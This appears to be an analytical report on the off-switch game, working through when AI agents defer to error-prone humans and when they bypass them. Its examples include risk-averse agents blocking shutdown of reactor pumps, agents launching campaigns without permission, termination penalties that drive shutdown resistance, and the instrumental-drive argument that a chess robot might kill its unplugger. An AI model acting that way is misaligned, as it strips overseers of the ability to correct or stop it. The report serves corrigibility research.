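Neth points out that any error rate above zero will make a robot stop deferring if the robot is confident enough. If U lay between −1 and 99, for instance, an error rate of about one in 10,000 would suffice. The argument therefore doesn't need an error rate above 1.2%, which may seem too pessimistic for a simple question about a hotel.

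Alice's two kinds of mistake do not matter equally. Of the 41 in the formula, 40.5 comes from good bookings that she wrongly vetoes, and only 0.5 comes from bad ones that she wrongly approves. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general rule that separates them. They allow the robot to have any beliefs and the human to make any pattern of mistakes, and treat a human who errs as a rational player whose utility function sometimes has its sign reversed. The robot's choice then depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average gain if it is good, its average loss if it is bad, and the chance that the human judges correctly in each case. Acting beats deferring when

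(chance good) × (chance of a wrong veto) × (average gain) > (chance bad) × (chance of a right veto) × (average loss)

This version follows from the paper's proof, because the printed formulas contain a slip. With a single error rate, it gives Neth's 1.2%. With two error rates, it implies that a confident robot will defer more readily to a lenient overseer than to a strict one. If Alice approves every good booking and half the bad ones, deferring is worth 40.25 and Rob still asks. If she vetoes every bad booking but also 2% of the good ones, deferring is worth 39.69 and Rob books without asking.

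A robot that stops deferring may switch itself off rather than resist shutdown. Suppose Rob thought the hotel was probably a bad idea, with U between −90 and 10. If Alice's error rate were above the same 1.2%, Rob would switch itself off without asking, in case she approved the booking by mistake.

A fixed error rate also treats large and small decisions alike, whereas people usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who allows the action with probability

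1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

When β is close to zero she almost never errs, and when β is very large she might as well toss a coin. In between, she makes most of her mistakes when U is close to zero. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly when a robot defers to such a person. If its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, it defers as long as

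|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

Suppose Rob's beliefs have an average of 40 and a standard deviation of about 29, as in the 90% case. Rob then defers to Alice as long as β is at most about 10.4. At that limit, she would approve a booking worth −5 about 38% of the time, but veto one worth 45 only about 1.3% of the time. Rob can tolerate many mistakes about small matters because each one loses little value.

### Listening without obeying

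With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40 to the confident Rob. Hearing Alice's answer and then deciding for itself is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel regardless of her answer. Even after a "no", Rob would think there was about a 16% chance that she wanted the hotel, and missing a good booking would lose far more value than making an unwanted one.

Neth concludes that deferring is different from learning. A robot that defers gets the human's answer but gives up the option of going ahead after a "no". Good's theorem covers only the gain in information, not the loss of that option. The loss does not matter in the original game, because the human is always right and the robot never wants to overrule her. If she can err, a robot may satisfy every condition of Good's theorem and welcome her opinion, but still refuse to let her decide.

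One could object that Rob is right to book, since overruling Alice serves her interests if she is quite likely to have misspoken. Neth accepts this reasoning if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But designers wanted an off switch because they could not be sure of specifying human preferences correctly, and specifying the right beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth also discusses a higher-stakes example from Russell, in which a robot considers a climate plan that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot starts out confident that people will accept this, even a small chance of misunderstanding them is a reason not to ask.

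Designers could strengthen a robot's incentive to defer by making it less confident than its evidence warrants. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot is most valuable to its user when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduces that value, especially when the robot has more actions to choose from. Suppose that U is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90 and that Alice errs 10% of the time. If Rob had been made to believe that the range was −40 to 60, Rob would defer to her, for a true average of 36.4, when booking would have been worth 40 on average.

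### Robots that learn from orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a human who gives a robot a series of orders, each of which it can follow or ignore. They compare a robot that always obeys with one that uses the orders to estimate what the human wants and then does what seems best. They prove that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. If the human sometimes gives the wrong order, a robot that estimates her preferences correctly can serve her better by sometimes disobeying.

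In the simulations, the robot obeyed less often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. Erratic humans gained more in the end from a robot that used its own judgment, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted. Rob's threshold explains the trend. Each order makes the robot more confident, so it learns less from the next one and tolerates less human error. Deference based on uncertainty therefore tends to weaken over time, unless the human makes no mistakes.

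Whether this is good for the human depends on the robot's model of her. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeyed too little if its model left out something she cared about, and obeyed more if its model included irrelevant features. For example, a robot that considers price and location but not noise will treat an order to avoid a cheap, central hotel above a nightclub as a mistake. Milli and colleagues suggest giving robots more complex models than they seem to need, so that they err on the side of obedience.

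Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines a robot with a bug in its reward function. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general theory behind the off-switch game. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on a human preference that the robot does not know. In 10% of cases, a programmer's error has reversed a sign, so the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

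The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the human wants, but both values it considers possible for the risky action are higher than the value of the safe action or of stopping. It therefore takes the risky action whatever the human orders. Under the off-switch theorem, a robot has a positive reason to defer only if it thinks its action could be harmful, and this robot has ruled that out. In 5% of all cases the risky action loses 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average payoff is negative and the human would be better off without the robot.

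Adding a shutdown command does not help if the robot decides whether to follow it. If the designers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. Her payoff is then 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. Even this fails if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where she could stop it. Carey argues that a shutdown mechanism should be small and simple enough for engineers to verify, and should work even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

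### When each side knows something the other does not

A human who always chooses rationally may still lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that this is enough to make an assistant act without permission. In one of their examples, the assistant writes code to delete some files. The computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

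| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, the human faces an even chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she refuses and the payoff is 0. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, which averages 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four possible results are then +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 1.75. Under this policy, which is the best available to them, the assistant bypasses the human half the time.

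If the assistant always asks, the human cannot tell from a request which code it has written. If the assistant could include that fact in each request, she would approve only the two combinations that work. The average payoff would rise to 2, and the assistant would have no reason to bypass her. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed, or if it knows nothing useful that she does not.

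Smaller improvements in what the human knows can have the opposite effect and make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example, the operating system is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the human sees only the first digit. The assistant does best by always asking, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the full version number, the assistant does best by running one type of code without asking and asking only about the other, which raises the average payoff to about 1.33. She refuses those requests on version 1.0, where the other type does the most harm, and agrees on the other two versions. If the assistant asked about both types, she would also refuse the first type on version 1.0, where it works, and the average payoff would be only about 1.17. The assistant may also defer less when it has less information of its own, or when it gains a limited ability to send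 messages.

These policies give the human the highest payoff she can get, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about, so maximising it by avoiding shutdown could harm her. They leave open how often such situations arise in practice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes their game as the most general variant of the off-switch game and adapts it to study which utility functions would keep an agent under human control.

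### When asking has a price

The off-switch game assumes that asking has no downside. In the hotel example, Alice might be in a meeting, and the harm from interrupting her might exceed the 0.5 that the confident Rob expects to gain by asking. The confident Rob would then book without asking, even if Alice never made mistakes. The less confident Rob would still ask as long as the harm was less than 8.

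*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) includes this cost in a model that also describes how the robot forms its beliefs. The human first sends the robot a list of her preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes she likes better. The robot uses the list to estimate her utility function and then decides whether to act, defer or do nothing. The human is boundedly rational, meaning that she chooses sensibly within limits, and in the main version of the model she sometimes confuses two options that are almost equally good.

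If sending messages uses no resources, a robot that is certain of a person's utility never defers to her if she sometimes makes mistakes. An uncertain robot defers if the value of what it expects to learn outweighs the harm from her likely mistakes. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference but does not guarantee it. If messages do use resources, a robot that is certain will not defer even to a perfectly rational human, because it would use those resources to get an answer it already knows.

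Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 problems, giving the robot 30 error-prone comparisons in each. A robot that used only its best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. They conclude that designers should avoid machine learning models that do not represent their own uncertainty. The simulation illustrates their proof more than it tests it, since a robot with only one estimate has no uncertainty by construction. It is unclear how far the advice applies to present-day language models. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture most of them use, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility.

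Benavoli and colleagues treat a robot that does not defer as having disabled its off switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates not deferring from disabling the off switch by adding an explicit shutdown command to the game, so the robot has one move that blocks its shutdown and another that causes it.

### Several agents, one human

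Agents that would each defer when working alone may not defer when working side by side. In an example by Agrawal and colleagues, separate agents control two advertising campaigns that a firm is considering. Each agent can launch its campaign, cancel it or ask the marketing manager. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true values but makes mistakes, with a β of 1.

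By the threshold given earlier, an agent acting alone defers to this manager if the expected value of its action is between −0.5 and 0.5. So if each agent knew that the other campaign was not going ahead, it would ask the manager, because asking is worth slightly more (0.49) than launching (0.48).

The result changes when both campaigns are possible. If the first agent expects the second to launch, it values launching its own campaign at −0.10 and asking permission at −0.18. Asking would allow the manager to run the second campaign alone, which the first agent thinks would be worse than running both. The second agent is in the same position, with values of 0.10 for launching and 0.03 for asking. If the second agent planned to ask, the first would still do slightly better by launching (0.41 against 0.39). If neither agent randomises, the only stable outcome is that both launch without permission.

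The agents in this example disagree about which campaign is better, but they share the goal of making the firm money. The problem arises because the value of running both campaigns isn't the sum of their separate values. If it were, the other campaign would add the same amount whatever an agent chose, so it wouldn't affect the agent's comparison. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when values add this way, agents that defer individually also defer as a group, however many there are.

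Agents can stop deferring when the combined value of their actions differs even slightly from a simple sum. Suppose running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15 beyond their separate values. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would defer if it were alone. If it expects the other campaign to run, launching its own adds 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it launches without asking. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures with many other ways of combining values. But both examples use agents that are already close to the limit. An agent that expected only 0.1 from its own campaign would keep deferring until the bonus exceeded 0.4.

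## When does risk sensitivity strengthen deference, and when does it reverse it?

The robots in the off-switch game compare options by their average payoff. When deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, Rob values a certain gain of 40 the same as an even chance of 80 or nothing. A cautious robot would prefer the certain 40. Caution often makes a robot more willing to ask Alice first, but it can also give the robot a reason not to ask, even if it places no value on staying switched on.

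### What caution cannot change

Suppose that Alice never makes a mistake and that Rob cannot override her veto. If she would like the hotel, deferring leads to the same result as booking and a better one than switching off. If she would dislike it, deferring leads to the same result as switching off and a better one than booking. Whatever Alice wants, Rob does at least as well by deferring as by either alternative, so deferring dominates both.

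This argument uses no probabilities, so it applies to many more agents than the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which is about expected utility. An agent with a concave utility function defers however concave the function is, because a better outcome still has a higher utility. An agent that judges each option by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions also has no reason not to defer, since deferring is at least as good as the alternatives under every distribution in the set.

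A few extreme agents are indifferent between deferring and switching themselves off. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes one that considers only an option's worst possible outcome. Its worst outcome is 0 whether it defers or switches itself off, so it might switch itself off without asking. It would still never book without asking, because the worst outcome of booking is a loss.

Risk aversion can therefore overturn deference only in combination with another factor, such as human error. Neth doubts that designers could restore the dominance argument by making a robot certain that people never err, because many tasks require an accurate picture of human psychology. For instance, a robot that had ruled out misleading signals would be at a serious disadvantage in the negotiation game Diplomacy.

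### A hotel and a cooling pump

When humans can make mistakes, the same degree of caution can make an agent either more or less likely to defer to them, depending on what happens while it is off. The calculations for the following two cases are original to this report.

In case A, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking is worth 45 if she does and −5 if she doesn't, and not booking is worth 0.

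In case B, an agent runs the cooling pumps of a chemical reactor and proposes to keep them running. It is 90% sure that the reactor needs cooling. If it does, running the pumps keeps everything normal, which is worth 0. If it doesn't, running them wastes 5 units of electricity. Switching the agent off stops the pumps, which is harmless if the reactor doesn't need cooling and causes damage of 45 if it does.

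| | Action is right (90%) | Action is wrong (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Case A: book the hotel** | 45 | −5 |
| **Case A: off** | 0 | 0 |
| **Case B: run the pumps** | 0 | −5 |
| **Case B: off** | −45 | 0 |

In both cases the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the action is right or wrong. Deferring differs from acting only when the human says no. A mistaken "no" has a probability of 0.9ε and lowers the agent's utility by some amount G. A correct "no" has a probability of 0.1(1 − ε) and saves the agent some amount L. The agent defers as long as

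0.1(1 − ε)L ≥ 0.9εG

which is the same as

ε ≤ 0.1L / (0.1L + 0.9G)

For a risk-neutral agent, G is 45 and L is 5 in both cases, so it defers up to an error rate of 0.5/41, or 1.2%. This is the same limit as for the confident Rob earlier.

Now give the agent the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.1x). This is CARA utility with α = 0.1, without the constant 1, which makes no difference to its choices. In case A,

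G = u(45) − u(0) = 1 − e^(−4.5) ≈ 0.989

L = u(0) − u(−5) = e^(0.5) − 1 ≈ 0.649

ε ≤ 0.0649 / (0.0649 + 0.890) ≈ 6.8%

In case B, L is the same, but G is much larger:

G = u(0) − u(−45) = e^(4.5) − 1 ≈ 89.0

ε ≤ 0.0649 / (0.0649 + 80.1) ≈ 0.08%

The cautious agent tolerates more than five times as much human error as the risk-neutral agent in case A, the hotel booking, but only about one fifteenth as much in case B, the pumps. In both cases it is avoiding the worst possible loss. In case A that loss is a bad booking, which Alice's veto usually prevents, whereas in case B it is an overheated reactor, which only a veto can cause.

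With an error rate of 1%, for example, deferring about the pumps carries a 0.9% chance of losing 45, while running them without asking carries a 10% chance of losing 5. The risk-neutral agent expects to lose 0.41 by deferring and 0.50 by acting, so it defers. For the cautious agent, deferring is as bad as a certain loss of 5.9 and acting is only as bad as a certain loss of 0.6, so it acts. It would defer to this human only if it were less than about 42% sure that the reactor needed cooling.

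Mild and extreme caution affect deference in the same direction, but by different amounts. The table shows the highest error rate at which each agent defers.

| | Case A (hotel) | Case B (pumps) |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk-neutral** | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| **CARA, α = 0.01** | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| **CARA, α = 0.1** | 6.8% | 0.08% |

Even in case A, more caution eventually stops strengthening deference. The highest error rate at which the agent still consults Alice rises to 50% when α is about 0.46. Above that value, the agent would rather switch itself off than book without asking, and the risk that Alice will approve a bad booking by mistake starts to count against consulting her. With α = 1, it switches itself off without consulting her if she errs more than about 6% of the time.

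### Why the game hides the difference

Case B is case A with 45 subtracted from both options when the action is right. The agent cannot affect whether the action is right, so a risk-neutral agent makes the same choices in both cases. The off-switch game includes only U, the difference in value between acting and being off, which is 45 or −5 in each case. The game always gives "off" the value 0, so a cancelled hotel and a stopped cooling pump are the same problem in it.

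If a robot has the human's utility U to work with, adding risk aversion would count her caution twice, because U already includes any dislike she has of risk. But the agents that designers might make risk-averse usually pursue something countable, like money or damage avoided, and for them the level of the outcomes matters as well as the difference between them.

The size of U affects the decision of Wängberg and colleagues' risk-neutral robot only through the average gain and the average loss. A cautious robot's decision also depends on how gains and losses vary around those averages. Case A uses only the averages from the earlier example, in which U could lie anywhere between −10 and 90. Restoring that full range leaves the risk-neutral threshold at 1.2% but raises the cautious robot's from 6.8% to 8.2%, partly because some bad bookings now lose up to 10 and partly because some good ones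 now gain very little.

Case B looks somewhat worse with a fixed error rate than it would with people who take more care when more is at stake. In the earlier model of such a person, β measures how erratic she is. In case B, the risk-neutral agent defers if β is at most about 9.3, and the cautious agent defers if β is at most about 6. At a β of 6, she would let the pumps run unnecessarily about 30% of the time but would stop them when the reactor was hot only about once in 1,800 times. The cautious agent will therefore defer to someone who makes many small mistakes, as long as she very rarely makes large ones.

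Case B applies to any process that is dangerous to interrupt. An agent halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database is in the same position if stopping there would leave neither copy usable. The agent's termination penalty, D, is zero in both cases, and the 45 is damage to the reactor. An engineer who found that such an agent had blocked its off switch might well mistake this for self-preservation.

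The engineer could check by changing what happens to the reactor after shutdown. If a backup system limited the damage to 10, the cautious agent would tolerate an error rate of about 4%, up from 0.08%. An agent that valued its own operation would still have that reason to resist shutdown.

### Refusing to hear the answer

The cautious agent in case B objects to obeying the human. It has no objection to hearing her opinion, because it maximises expected utility and I. J. Good's theorem on free information applies to it however curved its utility is. Neth has another argument, about agents that would prefer not to hear the opinion at all. Some of them follow Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, her rule is

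REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The risk function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = $25 to an agent that values every dollar equally. The agent with square-root utility also valued that flip at $25.

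To value a gamble with more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each further improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. A gamble that pays $1 half the time, $2 a quarter of the time and $4 a quarter of the time averages $2. If r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.0625 × 2, or about $1.38, to the agent.

Buchak showed in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that people who choose in this way can have good reason to turn down free evidence. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *Is it Rational to Have Faith?* (2019) gives numbers for one of her examples. Anna is deciding whether to marry Bates, who is on trial. Marrying him is worth 10 if he is innocent and 0 if he is guilty, and not marrying him is worth 1. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the court will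 find him innocent. He is 99% likely to be innocent if it does, and 12% likely if it finds him guilty. Her risk function is r(p) = p².

Before the verdict, Anna thinks Bates is 90.3% likely to be innocent, so marrying him now is worth 0.903² × 10, or about 8.15. If she waits and the court finds him guilty, marrying him will be worth only 0.12² × 10 = 0.144, so she will refuse him. Waiting therefore gives her 10 with probability 0.891 (an innocent man, acquitted), 1 with probability 0.1 (a conviction) and 0 with probability 0.009 (a guilty man, acquitted). Its value is

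0 + 0.991² × 1 + 0.891² × 9 ≈ 8.13

Anna does slightly better by marrying him before the verdict. The handout shows a much larger gap, 9.03 against 8.11, because it doesn't square the 0.903.

If Anna maximised expected utility, she would marry Bates even after a conviction, because a 12% chance of 10 is worth 1.2 and refusing him is worth 1. The verdict would not change her decision, so she would be happy to wait for it. The risk-averse Anna would refuse him after a conviction, and she can see beforehand that this is a bad plan. It gains her 1 in the 8.8% of cases where the court convicts a guilty man, but loses her 9 in the 1.2% of cases where it convicts an innocent one.

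The loss can be much larger. In *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, Kinney and Bright describe John, who can buy a $50 train ticket or borrow his roommate's pass and risk a $250 fine. He thinks there is a 20% chance that inspections are biased in favour of white passengers like him. His chance of being caught is 10% if they are biased and 50% if they are not. Without further information, he buys the ticket.

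A risk-neutral John would pay up to $5 to find out whether inspections are biased, because he could then sometimes travel free. With r(p) = p², he would pay up to $6.30 not to find out. If he learned that inspections were biased, he would borrow the pass and risk the full fine. Before he finds out, the chance of that happening is only 2%, but it outweighs the free journeys.

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, report that the problem affects not just Buchak's formula but every theory that allows a well-known pattern of cautious choices named after the economist Maurice Allais. This result assumes that agents choose whatever looks best at each step. They note that an agent able to stick to a plan has no such reason to avoid evidence. If Anna could resolve to marry Bates whatever the court decided, waiting would not harm her.

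### Aversion to unknown probabilities

Agents that dislike unknown probabilities can refuse free information too. Suppose an agent can take either 40 cents or a bet that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. It judges each option by its lowest expected value, so it values the bet at 50 cents and takes it. Someone has tossed a second coin, whose bias nobody knows, and offers to reveal whether the two coins match.

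If the two coins landed the same way, the probability that the fair coin landed heads becomes the second coin's unknown probability of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If they landed differently, it becomes 1 minus that unknown probability. Whichever answer it hears, the agent values the bet at 0 and takes the 40 cents. It can foresee this, so it would pay up to 10 cents to avoid hearing the answer. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, examine this conflict between imprecise probabilities and the idea that free evidence can do no harm.

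In the off-switch game, the effect of uncertainty aversion depends on which probability the robot does not know. In case A, consider a robot that judges options by their lowest expected utility but is otherwise risk-neutral. If it knows only that Alice's error rate is between 0 and 5%, the expected utility of deferring could be as low as 38.45, so the robot books for 40 instead. A robot that assumed an error rate of 1% would have deferred.

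Now suppose the error rate is known to be 2%, but the chance that she wants the hotel could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. At worst, booking is worth 35 and deferring is worth 35.26, so the robot defers. It would have booked if it had been certain that the chance was 90%. This robot therefore defers more when it is unsure about its own proposal, whereas doubts about Alice's judgement make it less deferential.

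### Does the argument apply when the human is always right?

Neth presents reluctance to learn and the possibility of misleading answers as separate reasons why a robot might not defer. In the original game, Alice's answer is never misleading, but the examples above all depend on evidence that could mislead or is hard to interpret. A court can convict an innocent man, and the news that inspections are biased may come just before John gets caught.

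In a footnote, Neth distinguishes two readings of the game. If Alice's answer takes effect automatically, Rob may refuse to defer because the answer could be misleading. If the answer is only advice and Rob chooses afterwards, he may refuse because hearing it could lead him to a worse choice. Neth adds that the distinction makes no difference in the original game.

If Alice's answer is perfect, it makes no difference whether the robot must follow it or can treat it as advice. After "yes", booking is at least as good as not booking in every remaining case, and after "no", it is worse in every remaining case. A robot that respects dominance will therefore do as Alice says even if her answer is only advice. The dominance argument then applies as before, so neither risk-weighting nor imprecise probabilities can make the robot book without asking.

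Risk-weighting strengthens Rob's reason to defer in case A. With r(p) = p², booking is worth −5 + 0.81 × 50 = 35.5, and deferring to a perfect Alice is worth 0.81 × 45 = 36.45. Rob therefore gains 0.95 by deferring, compared with 0.5 if he is risk-neutral.

When Alice can err, the risk-weighted Rob accepts a binding veto up to an error rate of about 1.3% in case A. The corresponding agent in case B accepts one up to about 1.2%, slightly below the risk-neutral figure. Risk-weighting has so little effect because squaring roughly doubles the weight of any small chance of a bad result, whether a loss of 5 or of 45. CARA utility moved the thresholds much further apart because it penalises large losses much more than small ones.

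If Alice's answer is only advice, the risk-weighted Rob faces the same problem as Anna. Suppose Alice's answer is wrong 3% of the time. After a "no", Rob would think there was a 22% chance that she wanted the hotel. Booking would then be worth −5 + 0.22² × 50, or about −2.6, so he would follow her advice. But before he asks, the plan of asking and following her advice is worth only 34.3 to him, less than the 35.5 from booking at once. Rob therefore books without asking, and would do the same for any error rate between about 1.3% and 4.9%.

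The risk-neutral Rob would be willing to listen to the same Alice, but would book even if she said "no". She cannot stop the booking in either case. This somewhat weakens Neth's argument about learning, because making a robot welcome information would not make it act on that information.

Robots that are unsure they will update their beliefs correctly are in a different position. Neth points out that there is no known efficient way even to approximate the correct update in general. A sophisticated robot would also realise that it is a physical system whose updating might malfunction.

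This matters even if Alice is always right, provided that her answer is only advice. Suppose the risk-neutral Rob thinks there is a probability δ that it will garble her answer and do the opposite. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41δ, so Rob stops asking once δ exceeds 1.2%. The effect is the same as that of the noisy phone line, except that the distortion happens inside Rob. A veto that takes effect automatically solves the problem because Rob no longer has to process the answer.

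### Could designers simply avoid these decision rules?

If risk-weighting and imprecise probabilities make robots harder to control, designers could build robots that maximise expected utility instead. Neth credits this reply to an anonymous referee and calls it reasonable. He answers that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want AI agents that share those attitudes, so agents that could not share them would have a significant drawback.

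The reply is stronger on risk than this answer suggests. Designers who want caution can get much of it from a concave utility function, and an agent with one never has reason to refuse free information. They would give up the pattern of choices Allais described and any special treatment of unknown probabilities. It is debatable whether people would miss these in an office assistant.

But the reply does not address human error or faulty updating, which can stop any expected-utility maximiser from deferring. Nor does it help in case B, where the agent that refuses to defer has a concave utility function and no unusual decision rule. Neth argues more generally that proofs of safe behaviour either rely on strong assumptions that real agents may not meet, or rely on weak assumptions and give guarantees too weak to be useful. The dominance argument can make do with weak assumptions about the agent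 only because its assumptions about the human are so strong.

### Incomplete preferences and orders that outrank the task

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes changing how the robot represents human preferences. Its first requirement, uncertainty, restates an earlier result by Benavoli and colleagues. The other two, incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities, affect what counts as an error and how much weight an order carries.

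A person's preferences are incomplete if she finds some options incomparable, meaning that she neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. The paper uses the example of a shop deciding whether to refund a customer, where the outcomes differ in money and in whether they comply with the returns policy. An employee may have no settled view on how much money would justify breaking the policy. If she has to choose anyway, she may choose one option today and the other tomorrow.

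A robot that assumes she always has a preference will interpret such reversals as mistakes. The paper proves that a human forced to choose between incomparable options appears boundedly rational to the robot. This makes the robot less willing to defer, just as real mistakes would. If one in twenty of her answers concerned options she could not compare, and she chose at random, the robot might conclude that she erred 2.5% of the time, twice the rate that the risk-neutral Rob tolerates in case A.

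The problem matters in practice because developers commonly train language models on forced choices. An annotator sees two answers and must pick the better one, with no option to call them incomparable. Adding that option would remove one source of apparent error, though slips and misunderstandings would remain.

The paper's last requirement concerns the size of utilities. Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, so enough of a small good eventually outweighs any large one. If obeying a shutdown order has an ordinary utility, some task will be valuable enough to justify evading the order. The paper proposes lexicographic utilities instead, which rank options the way a dictionary orders words. The robot first compares options by whether they respect the human's instruction about shutdown, and if they tie, by how well they do the task.

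The preference also has to depend on what the human says, because a robot that always preferred to be off would be useless and one that always preferred to be on would resist shutdown. Under the proposal, the robot prefers to shut down if the human has told it to, and to continue if she has told it to continue. The paper claims that this solves the shutdown problem in theory, but acknowledges that the preference is hard to learn from data about human choices.

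A robot with these utilities would obey an order to stop the pumps in case B at any error rate, because no amount of damage to the reactor could outweigh the order. The proposal is designed to produce this obedience, but the humans would have to bear the results of their mistakes. With an error rate of 5%, letting them decide loses 2.05 on average, compared with 0.50 for running the pumps without asking.

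The priority also applies only to orders that a human has given. It gives Rob no reason to consult Alice before booking her hotel, so the robot would still need to be uncertain about her wishes to do that. The priority is hard to combine with ordinary risk because, if avoiding disobedience always comes first, a one-in-a-billion difference in the chance of disobeying a later order outweighs everything the task could achieve. Almost any action might slightly affect whether a later order gets through, so a robot that tracked such small differences might rarely get to consider its task.

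## What changes when the agent also dislikes being switched off?

In the off-switch game, when Alice says no to a hotel booking she also switches Rob off. So far Rob has lost nothing by this except the booking. We can add a termination penalty, D, with a single extra term. If Alice never makes a mistake, the three options are then worth

act: E[U]

switch off: −D

defer: E[max(U, 0)] − D × (chance of a veto)

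If U is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, Alice vetoes 40% of bookings. Deferring is worth 18 − 0.4D and booking without asking is worth 10, so Rob stops deferring once D exceeds 20. If Rob is more confident, with U between −10 and 90, deferring is worth 40.5 − 0.1D and booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob stops deferring once D exceeds 5.

Each limit equals the average loss from the bookings that Alice would veto. A veto saves Rob that loss but imposes a penalty of D, so Rob is willing to risk a veto only if the loss is larger than D. The chance of a veto cancels out because it multiplies both the loss avoided and the penalty.

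A large enough penalty makes Rob act against its own estimate of what Alice wants. Suppose U lies between −60 and 40, so that the booking is worth −10 on average. With no penalty, Rob would ask Alice, or switch itself off if it could not ask. With a penalty D of 35, booking is still worth −10, but asking is worth −13 and switching itself off is worth −35, so Rob books the hotel even though it expects Alice to dislike it.

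The penalty is negative for an agent whose main goal is to be turned off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes that people put barriers between such an agent and shutdown, then remove them once it has finished a task. The hotel game shows why the barriers would be needed. With U between −40 and 60, Rob switches itself off without consulting Alice if D is below −30, because being off is then worth more to it than the average good booking. It defers only when D is between −30 and 20.

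All these limits depend on Alice's veto also switching Rob off. If she could cancel the booking and leave Rob running, D would drop out of the comparison, and Rob would defer no matter how much it disliked being off.

### Why confidence makes deference fragile

An agent with a fixed D can defer at first and stop deferring later because it has learned more. With a D of 10, the less confident Rob values deferring at 14 and booking at 10, so it asks. The confident Rob values deferring at 39.5 and booking at 40, so it books without asking. A tester who tried the agent early on would find it willing to be switched off, even if it later stopped deferring.

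The limit fell from 20 to 5 because the possible losses became smaller, not because they became less likely. If Rob were 99% sure that an action was good but thought a mistake would bring a loss of 1,000, it would keep deferring up to a D of 1,000. In many ordinary tasks, though, an agent that becomes more confident also expects milder mistakes, as Rob does here.

Rob's confidence matters more when Alice can make mistakes. She can wrongly veto a booking only if it is good, so the confident Rob expects more wrongful vetoes, and with each one it loses the booking and incurs D. An error rate of 1% lowers the confident Rob's limit from 5 to about 0.8, but the less confident Rob's only from 20 to about 19.3.

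If Rob is certain that the booking is good, a veto cannot prevent any loss, so nothing offsets the penalty. If Rob also expects any chance of a veto, it books without asking, as it would even if D were zero. The penalty changes Rob's choice only if Rob would lose nothing else from a veto, perhaps because Alice's travel agent will book the same room anyway. Rob would then be indifferent if D were zero, but any positive D makes it refuse to ask.

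### You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead

Even when D is zero, an agent may resist shutdown for instrumental reasons. Omohundro (2008) expected this of advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess when turned off. Russell (2017) told a conference that death isn't bad in itself but makes it hard to fetch the coffee.

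*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the chess robot example. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, it has a reason to stop him permanently, and the essay points out that a utility function about chess gives no negative weight to murder.

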